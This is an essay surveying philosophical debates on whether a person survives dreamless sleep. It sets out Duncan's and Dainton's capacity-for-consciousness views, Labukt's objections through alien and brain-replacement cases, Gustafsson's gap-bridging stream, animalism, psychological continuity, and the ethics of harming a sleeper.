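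Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to avoid relying on such reactions to imaginary cases. When you think "2 + 2 = 4", you can be certain that the thought exists and that you are thinking it. The thought takes at least a few milliseconds, so you can also be certain that you lasted that long. The same holds for the next few milliseconds, and since identity carries over from each interval to the next, you last as long as your stream of consciousness continues.

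So you can survive the loss of anything the stream can continue without. If aliens destroyed everything but your cerebrum while you were thinking "2 + 2 = 4", and kept the cerebrum working, you would finish the thought, so you would have survived even though the human animal had not. Duncan also considers theories that offer two ways of surviving, and thinks they lead to contradictions. If having either the same brain or the same right arm were enough, a man who received Peter's arm and the man who kept Peter's brain would both be Peter.

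The argument is strongest for a single thought. Strawson, who believes that subjects last at most three seconds, could agree that you certainly last as long as one thought but deny that one subject has the whole series. And when you reach "4", your only evidence that you thought "2" is a very recent memory, which is less certain than your awareness of what you are thinking now.

### The bridge problem

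These three claims cannot all be true: a person lasts only as long as their stream of experience, the stream stops in dreamless sleep, and the person who wakes up is the one who fell asleep. Philosophers call this the bridge problem. Johan Gustafsson writes in an abstract on PhilArchive that every theory that analyses personal identity as continuity of experience has to deal with it.

If Descartes was right that we have some experience all night, sleep doesn't raise the problem, but deep anaesthesia still might. If he was wrong, the problem may arise several times a night, because a sleeper can pass in and out of dreams.

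Nearly everyone wants to say that we survive sleep. Duncan says that he took a nap and survived it, and admits he has little to add except that this is obvious and that our ideas of responsibility and our hopes for the future depend on it. We know that we survive the night partly because other people have watched us breathing and partly because we wake with our memories. But both would be true even if one subject of experience had ended and another had begun.

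### Capacities instead of experiences

The usual solution is that a person lasts as long as her capacity for consciousness does. Dainton (2008), in *The Phenomenal Self*, holds that a self is a system of capacities for experience, and that this system can survive while it produces no experience.

Erdenk quotes the definitions that Dainton first gave in 2004. An experience producer is anything that can directly produce experience, perhaps including a region of the cortex. Several producers form one system at a given moment if their experiences occur together, or would if the producers were active. Systems at neighbouring moments belong to the same self if the earlier system's experiences flow into the later one's, or would if both were active. At 1.30 the woman's brain produces neither sights nor sounds, but if it did, she would see and hear together, and the experience would continue into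 the next moment. Such links connect each moment to the next from 11.00 at night to 7.00 in the morning.

Whether a sleeper remains one self on Dainton's view depends on how we imagine the producers of experience becoming active. If slow waves have cut off two parts of the sleeper's cortex from each other, waking the whole brain would produce one stream of consciousness, but activating the two parts as they are might produce two. Dainton needs to imagine the whole brain waking, because otherwise a sleeper could become two selves without having any experience.

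Duncan relies more on the physical parts. On his definition, a person has the capacity for consciousness if her parts are arranged so that she is conscious, or would be if someone stimulated her appropriately. Alarm clocks, vigorous shaking, cold water and even cardiopulmonary resuscitation count as appropriate. Adding, removing or rearranging the parts directly responsible for consciousness doesn't count, except for the small rearrangements that any stimulation causes. Otherwise a lump of dead tissue would have the capacity too, since somebody might be able to rebuild it into a brain.

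He suggests testing whether a capacity at one moment is the same as a capacity at the next by removing everything that differs between them and asking whether the rest could still support consciousness. Suppose a woman's capacity depends on 1,000 small structures, any 600 of which would be enough. If surgeons replace 300 at once, the remaining 700 pass the test and she survives. If they replace 500 at once, she doesn't survive, because the remaining 500 are too few. But they could replace 300 on each of four nights, and so replace nearly all of them, because each step would pass.

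Peter van Inwagen objects that we can't tell whether a consciousness has continued until we know whether the same thinker has. Duncan replies that, with this test, we can follow the parts without first deciding whose they are.

In Duncan's sense, a dreamless sleeper has the capacity for consciousness all night. This is compatible with McKilliam's suggestion that her capacities may be "off-line", because shaking her can bring them into use even if they are unavailable until then.

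### The Conspiracy

Labukt argues that an idle capacity is a much less convincing basis for survival than experience. In a case called the Conspiracy, aliens anaesthetise you and Barack Obama. They keep the part of your brain that produces consciousness in a vat and destroy the rest of your brain and body. Then they destroy the corresponding part of Obama's brain and replace it with yours. A few hours later, somebody wakes up with memories of winning re-election as president.

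On the phenomenal approach, that person is you, because he has your capacity for consciousness. Labukt doesn't expect everyone to agree, but thinks more people would doubt that he is you than if you had stayed awake throughout. Peter Unger had already noticed in 1990 that we are more willing to believe someone survives a drastic change if they have experiences the whole way through.

It would be very odd if an ordinary anaesthetic determined whether someone survived an operation, so the waking and anaesthetised versions should have the same answer. Defenders of the phenomenal approach can argue from the waking version that, since a continuous stream of experience is clearly enough for survival, the capacity for one must be enough too. Unger instead argues that we should trust our judgement about the cases without experience, because he thinks its presence distracts us.

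Duncan's reply to Unger is better than most because it doesn't begin from reactions to strange operations. But it shows at most that a continuing stream of consciousness is enough for survival. To reach the capacity view, he adds that we survive naps and that mixed theories fail, so his argument for that view assumes that we survive sleep and can't be used to support it.

### Replacing the brain in ten seconds

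Labukt's other cases concern how much of the brain has to stay the same. In Phenomenal Replacement 1, aliens anaesthetise you and take ten seconds to replace every neuron in the part of your brain that produces consciousness, one at a time, with a perfect copy. In Phenomenal Replacement 2, they anaesthetise you, destroy that whole part at once, and install a perfect copy ten seconds later. In Phenomenal Replacement 3, you are awake with your eyes closed, enjoying a piece of chocolate, while they replace the neurons one at a time, and the taste never changes.

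Dainton and Duncan would say you survive the gradual replacements but not the sudden one. Jeff McMahan, who also ties survival to the physical basis of consciousness, would say you don't survive any of them, because he thinks you can survive complete replacement only if it happens much more slowly.

Labukt finds neither position comfortable. When you are unconscious, the gradual replacement seems as bad as the sudden one, and it is hard to believe that a few moments of contact between old and new neurons could save your life. When you are tasting chocolate, it is very tempting to think that you continue to exist along with the taste. Labukt points out that the replacement could be happening to you now, and asks whether you would really be gone in a few seconds. But Phenomenal Replacement 1 and 3 differ only in whether you are conscious, which shouldn't matter, so at least one of these reactions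 must be wrong.

A defender of Dainton can choose the chocolate case and accept the consequences. In Phenomenal Replacement 1, there was something at every moment that could have carried your experience forward, and if the aliens had forgotten the anaesthetic, you would have noticed nothing. In Phenomenal Replacement 2, there was a period when nothing could have carried it forward. This difference is not special to consciousness. Many people think a ship survives if its owners replace the planks one by one, but not if they burn it and build an exact copy.

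That reply is consistent, but it means that the people who wake after the sudden and the gradual replacement would be exactly alike, and neither could ever find out whether they were the original. It also makes the approach less appealing, since its appeal came from cases where survival seemed obvious from the person's own point of view.

None of this makes it doubtful that we survive an ordinary night. Most of the molecules in a brain are gone within months, but a sleeper wakes with almost exactly the brain she went to bed with, and on nearly every theory she survives that. The cases do make it less clear that she survives *because* she kept a capacity for experience.

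### When the capacity goes too

Some comas probably involve damage to the part of the brain that produces consciousness, so that for a time no stimulation could wake the patient. If the brain heals, hardly anyone doubts that the same person wakes up, but Duncan's criterion implies that a new person does.

Duncan discusses such a case in a note. Aurora loses the capacity for consciousness through a brain injury, her brain heals, and a woman wakes up "as if from the dead". On his view this woman isn't Aurora. He accepts that, but suggests that anyone who doesn't could allow capacities on either side of a gap to be linked by enough causal dependence or enough overlap in parts. Aurora would then stop existing and later come back.

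Other defenders use a looser idea of capacity. Dainton and Bayne think it highly implausible that a brief malfunction would end a person's existence. They say a person also survives if she has a second-order capacity, meaning that her brain will recover its ability to produce consciousness if left to itself under normal conditions. Dainton later considered allowing a "defective" capacity, one that fairly minor alterations would repair, no matter who made them.

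Labukt tests these proposals on the case of a patient who is under anaesthetic while her tonsils are removed. In each version the surgeon, by mistake or on purpose, disables the part of her brain that produces consciousness, and a person with exactly the same brain wakes up on schedule. The table shows whether the person who wakes is the patient under each definition, with ordinary sleep for comparison.

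| What happens | Intact capacity | Brain will recover by itself | Minor repairs would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | survives | survives | survives |
| 1. A drug causes small structural changes, which the brain reverses | doesn't survive | survives | survives |
| 2. The same changes, which the surgeon reverses with another drug | doesn't survive | doesn't survive | survives |
| 3. A laser wrecks the region, and a machine restores it atom for atom | doesn't survive | doesn't survive | doesn't survive |
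| 4. The surgeon dissolves the region in acid to get rid of a demon, and the machine rebuilds it | doesn't survive | doesn't survive | doesn't survive |

The second version is a good objection to Dainton and Bayne. Whether the reversing chemical comes from the patient's brain or a syringe seems irrelevant to whether she still exists. The last two versions are less clear. Labukt thinks she survives the laser and, after some hesitation, can't see what harm the acid does her either, but doesn't expect everyone to agree.

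Loosening the definition also makes the earlier problem worse. If a damaged capacity is enough for you to survive, the aliens in the Conspiracy could also destroy much of your consciousness-producing tissue and repair the rest with Obama's neurons. No stream of consciousness could have run from you to the man who wakes up, so it is even harder to believe that he is you. Dainton concedes that many borderline cases would lie between a defective capacity and none, and counts this against the looser view. This may be less of a drawback than he thinks, since baldness also has many borderline cases, and consciousness does too if Schwitzgebel is right.

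### A stream that jumps the gap

Gustafsson solves the bridge problem by denying that dreamless sleep breaks the stream of consciousness. He suggests that the last experience before the gap and the first one after it can be directly connected, so that the person experiences them together. The night would then be like a cut in a film, where one scene runs straight into the next even if they were filmed weeks apart.

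Erdenk objects that Gustafsson has to say which experiences connect, and that Gustafsson picks them out as the ones the same brain produces. The brain would then keep the person the same, rather than the stream of experience. This doesn't follow, because the brain might explain why two experiences connect without being what the connection consists in. The brain presumably also explains why the taste of chocolate continues from one second to the next.

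The evidence is a bigger difficulty. Labukt notes that Gustafsson relies on very few introspective reports, though people's contrary impressions aren't decisive either. Someone who wakes from dreamless sleep is often confused, and may already have forgotten an earlier dream that her first waking moment continued. People woken in a laboratory may fail to notice several minutes without experience between a dream and the alarm. But someone can fail to notice a gap without experiencing both sides of it together.

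Even if Gustafsson is right about ordinary sleep, a single night on which the connection failed would end one person and begin another. Labukt finds this very hard to believe, because most people think dreamless sleep breaks the stream of consciousness, and nearly everyone agrees that we survive it.

### Existing on and off

We could instead accept that the person isn't there at 1.30. Perhaps she exists intermittently, like a watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles, or perhaps she ends for good when her experience stops and someone else wakes up with her memories.

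Intermittent existence is the milder view, but it must explain what makes the morning person the same as the evening one. The stream of consciousness can't, because it stopped. Labukt considers the answer that the same matter produces both streams. The patient would then survive even the acid, but nobody could live long, because the matter in the brain changes. If we also allow slow replacement, aliens could collect the discarded molecules over several years and build a second brain from them. You would then be two people, one with your original matter and one with the brain you've had all along. An indivisible soul would avoid these problems, because it can't lose parts or be copied, but few defenders of the phenomenal approach want to rely on one.

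The view that we end whenever the stream of consciousness does is simpler but much harder to accept. A woman with five stretches without experience a night would have had about 146,000 successors by the age of 80. Strawson defends a more extreme view of this kind, in which subjects last only seconds, and he admits how revisionary it is. In *Crossing the bridge*, a reply to Strawson and Dainton, Stokes resists the assumption that my feeling that it was I who went to bed last night is about the same thing as a philosopher's theory of what lasts. If they are about different things, the disagreement may be less sharp than it looks.

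### Memories, beliefs and animals

Two older accounts of identity do not need anything to bridge a gap in experience. On the psychological account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes, a person lasts through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits. A sleeping man still believes that Paris is in France and still intends to visit his sister on Sunday, so these chains continue through the night even if he experiences nothing. His beliefs are idle while he sleeps, but the account does not require experience.

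The psychological continuity account has trouble with other cases. Severe dementia can destroy nearly all of a patient's memories of events and change her character, and the account then seems to imply that she no longer exists. A man who expects to develop dementia would then have no selfish reason to arrange good care for the future patient, who would supposedly be someone else. On the phenomenal approach he does have a selfish reason, because the capacity for experience seems to outlast the memories. The encyclopedia also points out that two future people could both be psychologically continuous with you, and you can't be both of them.

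The other account is animalism, which Madden (2024) introduces in *Personal Identity and the Self* as the claim that we are biological organisms. A human organism breathes, digests and repairs itself all night, so on this view the woman in bed at 1.30 still exists, just as a sleeping dog does. She would also go on existing under anaesthesia or in a coma, even if her capacity for consciousness were damaged, as long as the organism stayed alive.

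The classic objection to animalism is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would seem to go with it, although no animal would. Duncan's case, in which aliens leave only a thinking cerebrum, raises the same objection. Madden reports that some animalists reply by questioning whether an organism's psychology is irrelevant to its survival. Lockeans often say that a person is an animal only in a derived sense, by being made of one, but Cleeveley (2024) finds that unsatisfactory and argues that one can be both an animal and a Lockean person. Eric Olson, a leading animalist, separates two questions that the phenomenal approach joins. He holds that we are animals, but that our reasons for caring about the future and holding people responsible follow psychological continuity. If he is right, it is easy to say that the woman survives the night, but her survival alone doesn't explain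 why it matters to her what happens in the morning.

### Harming someone in dreamless sleep

Painlessly poisoning the woman at 1.30 would do her a terrible wrong, even though she feels nothing and wants nothing in particular at that moment. Bradford's *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity* (2023) says many philosophers tacitly hold that a being can be well or badly off only if it is capable of phenomenal consciousness. Bradford rejects this view, but even this view need not exclude the sleeper, because it requires only that she be capable of experience. If it required experience itself, she would stop having any welfare each time her dreams ended.

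On the capacity view, the woman exists at 1.30, and the killer has deprived her of Tuesday's breakfast, her daughter's wedding and everything else she would have had. If people exist intermittently, he has still harmed her by stopping her from coming back. But if a person ends whenever her stream of consciousness does, the woman who went to bed was already gone when he arrived. He has only prevented somebody new from coming into existence, which most people think is far less bad than murder. That is a strong reason to reject this last view, if the ethics of killing can count as evidence about what persons are.

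How strictly we define the capacity also affects who can be harmed. In the second tonsillectomy case, Duncan's definition implies that the patient stopped existing when the drug damaged her brain. A surgeon who withheld the antidote out of laziness would then have done her no further harm, since the antidote would only have created a new patient. It seems much more plausible that he would be letting her die. Dainton and Bayne's second-order capacity is too broad. Unless they restrict it to beings who have been conscious before, it covers embryos as well as patients in comas, because an embryo will also become conscious if left alone in normal conditions.

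Gottlieb doubts that continuity of experience, let alone a capacity for it, is enough to give anyone a reason to care about her own future. He imagines that John dies and his stream of experience continues in an afterlife, without beliefs, desires, memories or the ability to attend to what he sees and hears. Gottlieb thinks John could be better or worse off there, yet has no reason before his death to look forward to it in the way we look forward to next week. Someone who expected the afterlife to be agonising might disagree. Either way, an ordinary sleeper differs from John because she keeps her memories and plans through the night.

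The capacity for consciousness matters to her because of the experiences it makes possible. Suppose the killer had instead used a drug that left her brain intact but reliably kept anything from waking her, so that she slept without experience for 40 years and then died. By Duncan's definition, she might have kept the capacity all that time, and so gone on existing, but she would have lost as much as if he had poisoned her. The capacity explains why the lost years were hers, but they would have been worth having because of the experiences in them.
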